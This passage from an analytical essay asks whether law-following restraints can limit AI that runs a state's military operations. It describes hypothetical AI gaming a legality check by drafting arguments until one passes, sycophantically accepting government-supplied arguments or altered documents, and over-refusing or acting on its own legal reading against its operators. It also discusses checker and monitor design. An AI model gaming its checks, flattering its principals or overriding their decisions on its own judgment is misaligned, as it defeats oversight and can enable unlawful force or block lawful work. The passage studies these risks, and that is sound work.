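Legal criticism alone did not stop the attacker in any of the four cases. It had more effect on states whose help the attacker wanted. Finucane reports that Spain and, at first, the United Kingdom limited military cooperation with the United States in 2026 because they considered the war illegal. An AI that plans or runs a state's military operations also provides help, and the attacker may find it harder to do without than a foreign airbase.

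Iraq in 1990 and Russia in 2022 violated clear law. Their wars therefore support the objection's third premise, that no independent authority settles the matter in time, but not the first.

### How much of the first premise survives

Four prominent wars cannot show how often governments have a plausible legal case, because smaller operations, such as a drone strike on a militia leader or an air raid on a weapons depot, are much more common. The wide readings of self-defence have more support for these operations, and other states often say nothing about them.

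The first premise is therefore too broad. A government can often make a respectable legal case for a limited strike against an enemy with a record of violence, and occasionally for a large war, but not for conquest. It would have no such case for seizing the coastal province. It might have one for striking the missile site, depending on how closely the neighbour was involved in the militia's raid and how soon the neighbour could use the missiles.

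The narrower premise still leaves a serious problem, because limited strikes can lead to larger wars. Each strike and reprisal gives both governments another incident to cite, and a government that had a plausible case for one round of fighting can present the next as its continuation. The United States did this with its June 2025 strikes when it defended the much larger campaign of 2026.

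## What a capable and loyal AI adds: finding and believing convenient arguments

A government that dislikes its lawyer's advice about a war can ask another lawyer. In early 2003 Michael Wood, the senior legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, told ministers that invading Iraq without a new Security Council resolution would be unlawful. The government relied instead on the attorney general, who eventually advised that the invasion was lawful. Wood's deputy, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, resigned, and she and Wood later gave evidence to a public inquiry.

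The objection's second premise is that a capable, loyal AI would make this kind of search much easier. The AI would find a respectable legal case for an order, or accept the one the government offered, without anyone resigning.

### Why legal skill can weaken a legal restraint

An AI that is better at law is probably better at obeying it when the law is clear and the AI only has to find it. But the AI in the missile-site case has two jobs that can conflict. Its main task is to carry out its government's air operations, and its law-keyed restraint also relies on it to judge whether an order is lawful. If it refuses an order, it fails at its main task, but the task can go ahead if it finds a legal argument that passes the check. The better it is at legal argument, the more often it can find one.

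*Treaty-Following AI* lists as an obstacle to treaties on advanced AI that agents might exploit loopholes, whether or not their states tell them to. Human lawyers exploit loopholes too, but they have less time and more to lose. Kennedy's imaginary judge might not find a reading that favoured the strikers before the ruling was due, and a lawyer who signs a far-fetched opinion may damage their career, a risk that an AI doesn't face.

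AI can already produce legal arguments easily. Charlotin and Ridi (2025), in *GenAI as an International Lawyer*, used Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o to write ten complete sets of written pleadings, with little human help, for the Jessup moot, a student competition that imitates a case before the International Court of Justice. The organisers let the researchers enter the pleadings anonymously. Jessup teams have to argue both sides of the same dispute, so the same skill could help an AI argue for or against a war, depending on which side it is trying to support.

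### What happens when the AI keeps trying

Suppose the AI drafts arguments for an order and checks each one, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance that fifty arguments all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, so the AI has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes. A stricter check lowers that chance, but more attempts can raise it again. If each argument has only a 1 per cent chance of passing, fifty attempts give a 39 per cent chance of success, and 250 attempts bring it back to 92 per cent.

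The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the attempts are independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using 128 maths problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves them on average 27 per cent of the time. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96 per cent of them within ten tries. Its measured success rates give only 61 per cent, because it almost never solves 44 of the problems, however often it tries.

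Orders to use force probably differ in the same way. Suppose the 5 per cent is an average over two equally common kinds of order, one for which each argument has a 10 per cent chance of passing and another for which no argument ever passes. Fifty attempts would then almost always produce a passing argument for an order of the first kind, but never for one of the second. The strike on the missile site is of the first kind, while seizing the coastal province for its gas is of the second, because every argument for it runs into the same ban on conquest. Repeated searching therefore does the most damage where the law is already unclear.

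That assumes the check never passes a hopeless argument by mistake, but real checks sometimes do. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, asked human experts to re-examine maths answers that an automatic check had passed. When a passing answer turned up within two attempts, 28 per cent of the passes were false, compared with 49 per cent when it took five to eight attempts. If a model rarely gets a problem right, most of its answers are wrong, so a pass is more likely to be the check's mistake.

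The lesson probably applies to law too, although a legal question may lack a single right answer and a good lawyer sometimes finds the best argument last. If an argument passes after forty-nine others have failed, the failures are a reason to doubt it, and an AI that records only the argument that passed discards that evidence.

The calculation also leaves out the arguments against the strike. An AI that can find arguments for the strike can also find replies to them, but it won't look for replies if it stops at the first argument that passes. If it also had to write the best case against the strike and compare the two, a fiftieth argument would help only if it was stronger than the best reply. So how easily the AI finds a convenient argument depends on both its ability and its instructions for searching.

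### Training that rewards agreement

An AI could also accept a weak argument without a long search. Its training may have taught it to agree with the people it works for, it may get the law wrong, or the government may give it misleading arguments or facts.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) measures it with posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven models first judged each quarrel independently and then replied to the person who wrote the post. All seven were more lenient in their replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed least, but it still moved from blaming the writer to excusing them in 27.7 per cent of cases, and it never moved the other way.

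Many researchers attribute sycophancy to the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, since raters may prefer to hear that they are right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests that it can start earlier. The paper tests a small model, SmolLM3, at different stages of its training on posts by people whom other readers had judged to be at fault. At one point midway through training, the model validated these people in about 5 per cent of its answers. After its developers had trained it to imitate example answers, it did so in 62 per cent. The finished model, also trained on preferences between answers, did so in 53 per cent. If larger models behave similarly, changing how people rate answers would not remove the problem.

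A quarrel between flatmates is very different from a legal question under Article 51. In legal work, the danger is more often that a model will select convenient facts than that it will flatter the user. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) argues that the main risk of giving a model a role such as defence lawyer is that it will include the facts that suit the role and leave out others. A court expects this from a defence lawyer because a prosecutor will supply the rest, but when an AI checks its own government's order, nobody has the job of supplying the facts it leaves out.

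*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as lawyers interviewing a client. The researchers built 461 cases from Chinese and American court opinions, so they could compare the client's version of events with what the court found. A simulated client told its version, and the model could ask questions before writing a legal memo. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. The researchers found that models often adopted the client's view of the dispute and then used their legal knowledge to support it.

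In one case a client complained of being underpaid. Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95 per cent of the relevant facts, and the interview supported every claim in its memo, so a reviewer who checked each sentence against the file would have found nothing wrong. But the memo resolved none of the legal issues, because the model accepted the client's theory without first establishing whether any contract or policy promised the disputed bonus.

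Zhang and colleagues did not have the same models advise the opposing party, so some of these failures may reflect poor investigation rather than a slant towards the client. Their cases also concern ordinary domestic law. Still, the pattern resembles that of the missile-site AI, which accepted the government's account of the militia and then confirmed that scholars had defended each legal step.

### Honest mistakes about custom

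An AI can get international law wrong, especially customary law, even if it has no tendency to please anyone. In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis (2025) asked ChatGPT and Meta AI about customary rules, pressed them with follow-up questions, and then checked some of the sources. They judged the answers against their own expertise and didn't score a fixed set of them, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often.

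ChatGPT correctly described how to identify customary international law, which is to look for a general practice that states accept as law. It also got several settled points right, including that custom forbids torture but not the death penalty.

The answers became much worse when Deeks and Hollis asked for evidence. One question was when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group, which matters to the missile-site case. ChatGPT said ten countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America supported the rule. Its only source was a University of Pretoria report about protecting gay and transgender people in Africa from violence, which did not record those countries' views on the rule. It then cited a meeting of the African Union's Peace and Security Council whose published record mentioned neither control nor state responsibility. Meta AI misidentified the International Court of Justice's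 1986 Nicaragua case as a 2001 US Supreme Court case.

When Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT how it reached its answers, it repeated the textbook method. In a separate conversation about its technical workings, it said that it predicted likely words and did not independently evaluate evidence of state practice. They concluded that it had imitated the analysis without carrying it out. The false citations are better evidence for this than either of ChatGPT's explanations, because a model can also be wrong about how it works.

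These results are old by AI standards. ChatGPT's information ended in July 2024, and a current agent can open and read a document before citing it. But some lawyers remain sceptical of newer models. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models are not yet fit to help judges interpret legal texts.

Even honest mistakes can favour war if the AI searches only for arguments that support the order. If it wrongly rejects one, it tries another, but if it wrongly accepts one, it stops searching and the aircraft take off. Its errors would cancel out over many neutral questions, but in a one-sided search they add up in the government's favour.

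### Arguments and facts supplied by the government

In the missile-site case the foreign ministry sent the AI a twelve-page opinion, so the AI did not need to search for an argument. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how models respond to one-sided arguments of this kind. They took 15 appeals that had divided the judges in the United States, England and Wales, or Ireland, and asked models to decide them from the facts alone. They then gave each model an argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the side it had rejected.

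Across 20 set-ups, the share of decisions that changed ranged from 7 per cent for a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 93 per cent for a version of Qwen3-32B. The large commercial models all changed fewer than one decision in five, which is encouraging, but a government could choose a more persuadable model. Not every changed decision is an error, because good judges had disagreed about all 15 cases.

Resistance also depended on when the argument was made. One version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 11 per cent of the time when the argument came with the facts, and 55 per cent of the time when the user argued back after it had decided. GPT-5.1 changed its decision less often when the user argued back. A ministry would naturally argue back if the AI refused its order, so a test that presents each order only once could make some models look much firmer than they are.

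The government could also supply a false text. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about European Union law along with legal documents that the researchers had subtly altered. The alterations changed when a rule took effect, where it applied or which rule prevailed. The instructions allowed the models to disregard misleading material, but the models often relied on the altered documents over their existing knowledge. Larger models were more susceptible, whereas in Suttle and Lillis's experiments larger models generally resisted one-sided arguments better. This is possibly because a capable model can detect the weakness in an argument but has little reason to doubt an official document.

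Facts are even harder to check, because the government controls the intelligence. If it falsely tells the AI that the neighbour's president ordered the militia's raid, the case for self-defence will look much stronger, and legal skill won't expose the falsehood. Models may also assume facts that strengthen a weak account. In another of the *DLawBench* cases, a client gave evasive answers about a damaging online report. The model Kimi-K2.6 treated the report as fabricated, although the interview had not established this.

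Deeks and Hollis warn that governments may also publish material online to change models' answers about international law. Forbidding this would be difficult, because states' public statements are part of the evidence for custom. A foreign ministry that publishes its legal views on self-defence every year may be trying to influence those answers, but it is also helping to make customary law in the ordinary way.

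### A separate checker with no stake in the order

None of this shows that an AI would follow the law less faithfully than the officials it replaces. In Posner and Saran's experiment, precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy affected those of human judges given the same case. ChatGPT also rejected some convenient arguments. When Deeks and Hollis suggested that the countries that still use the death penalty were merely persistent objectors to a ban (states exempt from a customary rule because they opposed it from the start), it explained why this was wrong. But most international lawyers would have found that question easy, and a government would seldom need a clever argument in an easy case.

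A more promising answer to the second premise is to have one AI plan the operation and another, which gains nothing if the operation goes ahead, judge the legal case for it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tries a version of this on 60 everyday disputes. The researchers told each dispute from both parties' points of view and varied which party the user was. The two models tested could each consult a copy of itself that did not know the user's side, and both mostly accepted the copy's decision. Hiding the parties' identities would be harder in a real war, because a description of the border, the militia and the missiles would usually identify the two states.

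The separate checker should also be given the case against the order. When Suttle and Lillis gave their models arguments for both sides, the models' tendency to agree with a single user had much less effect. But the quality of the advocates still affected the outcome. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 to more than 90 per cent of trials, depending on which model was judging, even though each argued both sides of the cases equally often. Switching which party went first changed between 11 and 58 per cent of decisions. A fair check would therefore need equally capable advocates, and should be run twice, with each side going first once.

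A second checker helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If each wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad arguments, a single checker has a 92 per cent chance of passing at least one of fifty bad arguments. Adding a second checker whose mistakes are independent reduces that chance to about 12 per cent, because only one bad argument in 400 gets past both. If the two always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 92 per cent.

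Evidence from mathematics suggests that AI checkers miss many of the same errors. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers in one set of problems fooled at least six of eight AI checkers. A majority vote can then make matters worse, because it reinforces any mistake that most of the checkers share. Checkers from different developers might have fewer errors in common, but they will have been trained on many of the same textbooks and government statements.

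Legal arguments also have no answer key. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge, and the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. That makes a checker of legal arguments harder to train and test than one for arithmetic. Even without an answer key, developers could test whether the checker's conclusion stays the same when the two states swap places.

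### Reasons that others can inspect

An AI can write down its reasons before an attack, whereas governments often produce their fullest legal defence afterwards, as the United States did over Iran in 2026. The AI's record would show which facts it relied on and who supplied them. It could also include every argument the AI tried, so that an inspector could see how many failed. The record would be evidence of how the AI reasoned but not proof, because a model's written reasons may not be its real ones.

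Inspectors could also compare records over time. One approval of a doubtful strike reveals little, but after a hundred decisions it would be easy to spot an AI that resolved nearly every doubt in its own government's favour. Spotting this bias could lead to a better model for the next crisis, although it would not undo the strikes. To stop a particular attack, someone has to read the record beforehand and have the power to intervene, which raises the question of whose reading of the law should bind the AI.

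These measures greatly weaken the second premise when the legal arguments are bad, because a capable AI need not search until it finds an excuse, and another system can reject many of the excuses it does find. They help less when the arguments are good. An impartial checker that examined the strike on the missile site might well report that serious lawyers would defend it and that others, perhaps more of them, would call it illegal. The AI would then have an honest account of the doubt, but its designers would still have to decide whether it should carry out the order.

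## Who decides what is lawful: the state, the AI or an outside body

An authoritative interpreter is a person or body whose reading of the law settles a question for others. In most countries, the highest court has this role. The objection's third premise is that before a war, no independent person or body has it, or at least none that can answer in time.

If serious lawyers disagree about whether a planned strike is lawful, the designers of a state-loyal AI have to decide whose reading of the law it will follow. They could tell it to accept its government's reading, rely on its own, or wait for an outside body to rule, and that choice determines how independent the legal restraint is of the government.

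### If the AI accepts its government's reading

Officials already mostly rely on the state's own lawyers to decide what is lawful. An American intelligence officer who doubts that an operation is legal asks the agency's lawyers, who can take a hard question to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small office in the Justice Department. The executive branch treats the OLC's opinions as binding. A state has good reasons to have one position on the law, and its lawyers may know secret facts that bear on the answer. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future AI agents to be able to consult lawyers in hard cases, and one working for a government would presumably consult the government's lawyers.

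But the president chooses who runs the OLC, and its opinions can stay secret for years. A US statute makes torture abroad a crime and defines it as an act intended to cause severe pain or suffering. In August 2002 the head of the OLC, Jay Bybee, signed an opinion, drafted largely by his deputy John Yoo, that physical pain was "severe" only if it matched the pain of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". The lawyers took this standard from statutes on health benefits, which use similar words to define a medical emergency. They also argued that the ban could not constitutionally limit interrogations the president ordered as commander-in-chief. A second opinion, issued the same day, approved ten techniques for a prisoner called Abu Zubaydah, and the CIA waterboarded him at least 83 times that month.

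Suppose an AI had been running that prison, with instructions to refuse torture but to accept the OLC's definition of it. The two opinions would have removed the restraint without any change to the AI's code, and its records would have shown full compliance.

Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office in 2003, withdrew the first opinion in June 2004, after it had leaked. In *The Terror Presidency* (2007), he described the office's power to issue "get-out-of-jail-free cards", because prosecutors are unlikely to charge an official for following the government's own advice. An AI doesn't fear prison, so it would not need this protection to act on the advice, only an instruction to defer to it.

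A government can also choose which of its lawyers to follow. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end American involvement in "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises it. The United States began bombing Libya in March 2011 with authorisation from the UN Security Council but not from Congress. As the deadline approached, the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, Caroline Krass, and the Pentagon's general counsel, Jeh Johnson, advised that the campaign counted as hostilities. President Obama instead followed the White House counsel, Robert Bauer, and the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, who thought it did not. While American drones were still firing missiles in Libya, Koh told a Senate committee that the term was ambiguous, and that the mission, the danger to American troops, the risk of escalation and the military means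 were all limited.

An AI would have stopped helping after 60 days if it deferred to the OLC, but not if it deferred to the president. The House refused to authorise the campaign or to cut off most of its funding, and a judge dismissed a lawsuit by ten of its members because they lacked standing. In 2025 the Trump administration extended Koh's reasoning to its strikes on boats that it accused of carrying drugs. It told Congress that the strikes were not hostilities because they put American forces in so little danger.

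Sometimes a government's lawyers leave part of the legal question to the leader they are advising. Britain's attorney general concluded in March 2003 that the legal case for invading Iraq needed evidence of further Iraqi breaches, so his office asked Tony Blair to confirm that there had been some. An official replied that this was unequivocally the prime minister's view. The public inquiry into the war later found it unclear what Blair had based that view on. An AI that relied on the attorney general's advice would therefore have been relying on Blair's judgment about whether Iraq had committed further breaches.

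O'Keefe and colleagues themselves ask how a law-following AI should treat the president's authority to interpret the law. An executive order of February 2025 makes the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general authoritative for the executive branch, and forbids its employees to advance a contrary reading as the position of the United States. If agencies applied the same rule to their AI agents, the agents would have to accept the president's reading of limits on the president.

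Designers could make deference harder to abuse, for example by having the AI accept only a legal opinion that a named lawyer had signed before the attack and that some members of the legislature had seen. Publicity helped to end the 2002 opinion, so these conditions could deter lawyers from signing opinions they would be ashamed of. They would do little against a government that was happy to defend a weak opinion in public.

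### If the AI relies on its own reading

An AI that read the torture statute for itself could have rejected the 2002 opinion. It would also have the power to decide whether its country may go to war, a question many judges avoid. In December 2002 the English High Court declined to rule on whether Security Council Resolution 1441 authorised an invasion of Iraq. American judges usually leave the legality of a war to Congress and the president. If judges with long careers and published reasons think they lack the standing to decide such questions, it is hard to see why an AI would have it.

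O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a developer's values because developers are unrepresentative. In a disputed case, however, the developer's training choices may determine which reading of Article 51 the AI adopts, and the developer would then be deciding what the AI treats as lawful.

When one government lawyer wrongly calls an operation illegal, a colleague can disagree, but a thousand copies of one model would probably all make the same mistake at once, perhaps during an invasion.

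Defenders of this design could reply that refusing to take part is different from ruling on a war. When Elizabeth Wilmshurst resigned from the Foreign Office in 2003 over the invasion of Iraq, she did not decide the question for Britain, and the invasion went ahead. Likewise, a government whose AI refused an order could give the work to people. This is a good answer as long as people can still do the work, but if the AI plans every sortie and the officers who used to plan them have retired, its refusal is close to a veto.

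An AI that accepts whatever its government says the law is can only justify what the government does, which is the failure Koskenniemi calls apology. If it instead enforces a reading its state never accepted, it can be criticized as utopian, the other failure he describes.

### If an outside body decides

An outside body could decide what is lawful, but states must first agree to this, and they can later withdraw their agreement. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in April 1984. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, lost that argument, and withdrew from the case in January 1985. That October it announced that it was ending its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Rulings can also take years. The Court gave its judgment in the Nicaragua case in June 1986, more than two years after Nicaragua sued. In the *Oil Platforms* case,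 it ruled in 2003 on attacks that had taken place in 1987 and 1988.

Courts can issue temporary orders much faster than final judgments. Ukraine applied to the International Court of Justice two days after Russia's invasion and had an order against Russia 18 days later. Ukraine had to argue that Russia's false accusation of genocide raised a dispute under the Genocide Convention, because Russia had not accepted the Court's general jurisdiction. In March 1999 Germany asked the Court to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. The Court issued an order the next day without a hearing, but Arizona still executed him.

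Russian officers ignored the Court's order in 2022, but an AI could be designed to stop when the Court ordered it to. Outside rulings might therefore restrain a state that used AI more than they restrain a state that relies on people, but only if the state installed such an AI and kept it running.

Some military decisions can't wait even a day for judges, such as a strike ordered before dawn or the response to a missile attack. One solution is to let the AI respond to an attack in progress and seek approval for anything less urgent. American surveillance law works similarly. A special court of federal judges rules in secret on applications to monitor suspected foreign agents, but in an emergency the attorney general may authorize monitoring first and apply within seven days. A similar panel could review the legal case for a planned strike.

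The surveillance court also shows the limits of the idea. It usually hears only the government's side, and it has granted the great majority of applications, though government lawyers revise or withdraw some weak ones first. Its judges belong to the state whose conduct they review, so a foreign country hit by a strike might doubt their independence.

A legislature could be the outside body instead. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1994 that parliament must approve armed deployments abroad, in advance except in emergencies. Members vote on whether a deployment is wise as well as lawful, and a majority may simply back the government. But members have an electoral mandate, which neither an AI nor its developer has.

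So the third premise is true of most wars today, but only because states have chosen not to appoint anyone to interpret the law. A government could appoint an interpreter for its own AI without waiting for a world court, but in 2026 the US government did the opposite.

### What the Pentagon asked for and Anthropic refused

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under contracts that limited how it could use them. In autumn 2025 it told the company to replace those limits with permission for "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In a January 2026 memorandum, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials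 to put such a term into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. The department still could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person. The company's chief executive explained why on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the law permits too much surveillance, and did not accuse the department of planning to break it. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

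Both limits applied to conduct that might be legal, so neither depended on what the law prohibited. They were also only written promises. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and could not see what the department did with the models.

Two days before the statement, Hegseth had given the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that the company endangered national security, while the second implied that Claude was essential to it. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation a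 little over an hour later.

### The case for letting elected government decide

Hegseth argued mainly on democratic grounds, writing that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, and Congress can pass a law or withhold money, but neither has such power over a company that writes its own rules of war into a contract. On this view, if the law on buying personal data is out of date, Congress should change it, and until then a supplier should not impose the rule it would like Congress to pass.

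Amodei accepted part of this. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, that it was free to choose other contractors, and that Anthropic would help it switch. Some critics of military AI share the department's worry. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026) that companies should not make decisions in warfare that are ultimately the obligations of states.

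The department also objected to Anthropic's limits on practical grounds. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had offered in December to consider exceptions to one of its limits, but that the department would have to call in real time to ask for them. A commander with drones approaching may not have time to call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government argued in court that Anthropic might cut off its service at any time because of its views on AI safety.

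Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the department for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected to the military depending on a supplier that has kept control over lawful uses of its product, because nobody can then be sure the product will work when it is needed.

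This is a persuasive case against letting a supplier decide, but a much less persuasive one for letting the department decide alone, because elected government also includes Congress, and courts interpret the laws Congress passes. The term "all lawful uses" does not specify who judges whether a use is lawful. If the department's own lawyers do, the term permits whatever they approve, and government lawyers approved waterboarding in 2002.

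### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI had already faced the same demand over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. According to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026), the company spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment. On 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the military's classified networks.

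OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the contract, which lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes". The contract bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control. OpenAI presents this limit as one of three red lines. The others cover mass domestic surveillance and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

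Read literally, the weapons clause protects human control only where some other rule already requires it, and the department writes its own policies. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes cannot loosen it. The published wording gives a date for one directive, January 2023. But the general phrase "Department policy" has no date, so the department's lawyers could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time.

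After criticism, the two sides added a clause against intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The clause covers commercially purchased data, which was Amodei's example, but it begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it bars only surveillance that is already illegal.

OpenAI relies at least as much on its control of the technology. The models run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates and updates, and its engineers work alongside the military. It argued that these arrangements made its red lines easier to enforce than limits in a usage policy. If its software can block a request, OpenAI has kept some power to apply its own reading of the contract, which is close to what Hegseth found intolerable in Anthropic. The Intercept, however, concludes that the drafting ultimately allows any use the government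 deems legal. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke it, but it could do so only after the breach.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In September The Intercept reported on contract documents it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. One described "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February recorded OpenAI's agreement to a contract version with the same number.

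OpenAI replied that the document was a draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the department had agreed to remove it. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said the document was not the final version. The department says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The 27 February version has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) notes that the government also blacked out an entire section on "System Oversight".

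The papers therefore show what the department wanted at some point, but not that OpenAI agreed to it. The request still matters for a restraint based on law, because a refusal rate counts refusals of lawful and unlawful orders alike. Some refusals are plainly mistakes, as when a model won't summarise a report because it mentions explosives, and a military has good reason to want fewer of them. But if a supplier had to keep the total as low as possible, a model that correctly refused illegal orders would look defective.

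### The court rulings of August and September

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the district court in San Francisco struck down one designation and Trump's ban on federal use of Anthropic's technology. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. But Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

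On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. Lin had discussed one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas gave more weight to the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

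The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Katsas observed that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years without suffering for it, and that the department acted only when the company refused a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation.

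The two statutes define a supply chain risk slightly differently. The one before Lin concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the one before the appeals court concerns sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Even so, capable judges disagreed, on much the same events, about whether a company that openly insists on limits resembles a saboteur. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to other kinds of threat.

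On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks it probably will, since it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the case was still pending in mid-November, so the September ruling stands for now. The same summary records that in April, with the United States at war with Iran, the court refused to suspend the designation and was reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". If judges hesitate to interfere with software purchases in wartime, they are also unlikely to rule quickly on the war itself.

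Neither court had to decide who judges whether a military use of AI is lawful. A law-keyed AI would make that question hard to avoid. In principle it would satisfy the Pentagon's term, because it would refuse only unlawful orders, but a commander could see a refusal based on the AI's own reading of Article 51 as no different from the unexpected shutdown that worried Katsas. The department would probably insist that its lawyers' reading be final, and a supplier that wanted the restraint to have any effect would have to demand a different interpreter, such as a panel of judges. The contract wording OpenAI published does not name one.

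## How an AI should act when the law is in doubt

In the missile-site case, the AI found that serious lawyers would defend the strike, and treated this as permission to carry it out. But other serious lawyers would call the strike illegal. If the law is unclear enough that lawyers can defend almost any attack, they can usually argue against it too. An AI that refused an order whenever there was a respectable legal argument against it would hardly ever fight. The objection's conclusion therefore depends on the burden of proof, meaning which side loses when the legal question stays open.

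Governments tend to set that burden in their own favour. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's public inquiry into the 2003 war, the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised on 7 March 2003 that there was a "reasonable case" for invading without a new Security Council resolution. He did not present this case as better than the case against invading. He thought it was enough because British forces had bombed Iraq in 1998 and Yugoslavia in 1999 on legal advice that was no stronger. Earlier advice had used the phrase "respectable legal argument", which he considered much the same test. A commentator in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, took "reasonable case" to mean at best a 50-50 chance in court.

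The head of the armed forces and a senior government lawyer then asked for a plain yes or no, because the people they spoke for might be personally liable for an illegal war. By 13 March Goldsmith had concluded that the better view was that the war would be lawful. He told the inquiry that he reached this firmer answer by "asking a different question", not by finding more legal arguments. The stricter standard did not stop the war, but the same adviser applied both standards, less than a week apart, with troops already in the region.

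### A threshold for refusal

Designers could express the burden of proof as a number. The AI would estimate the probability that an order is unlawful, and refuse the order if that probability exceeded a threshold, *t*. The treaty-following agent that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe works roughly this way. The table applies two thresholds to three orders, with invented probabilities.

| Order | Probability that it is unlawful | *t* = 0.9 | *t* = 0.1 |
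|---|---|---|---|
| Annex a neighbour's province | 0.97 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Strike a neighbour that the government fears will attack | 0.5 | Carry out | Refuse |
| Repel an invasion | 0.05 | Carry out | Carry out |

The threshold changes the outcome only for the strike. At 0.9 the restraint would not stop the strike, so the objection holds there, but at 0.1 it would, even though the law is equally uncertain in both cases.

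How likely an order must be to be unlawful before an AI should refuse it depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the order is unlawful, *H* the harm of carrying out an unlawful order, and *C* the harm of refusing a lawful one. Obeying has an expected harm of *pH* and refusing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*, so refusing is better when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). This threshold should be 0.1 if carrying out an unlawful strike is nine times as bad as refusing a lawful one, and 0.9 if the reverse is true.

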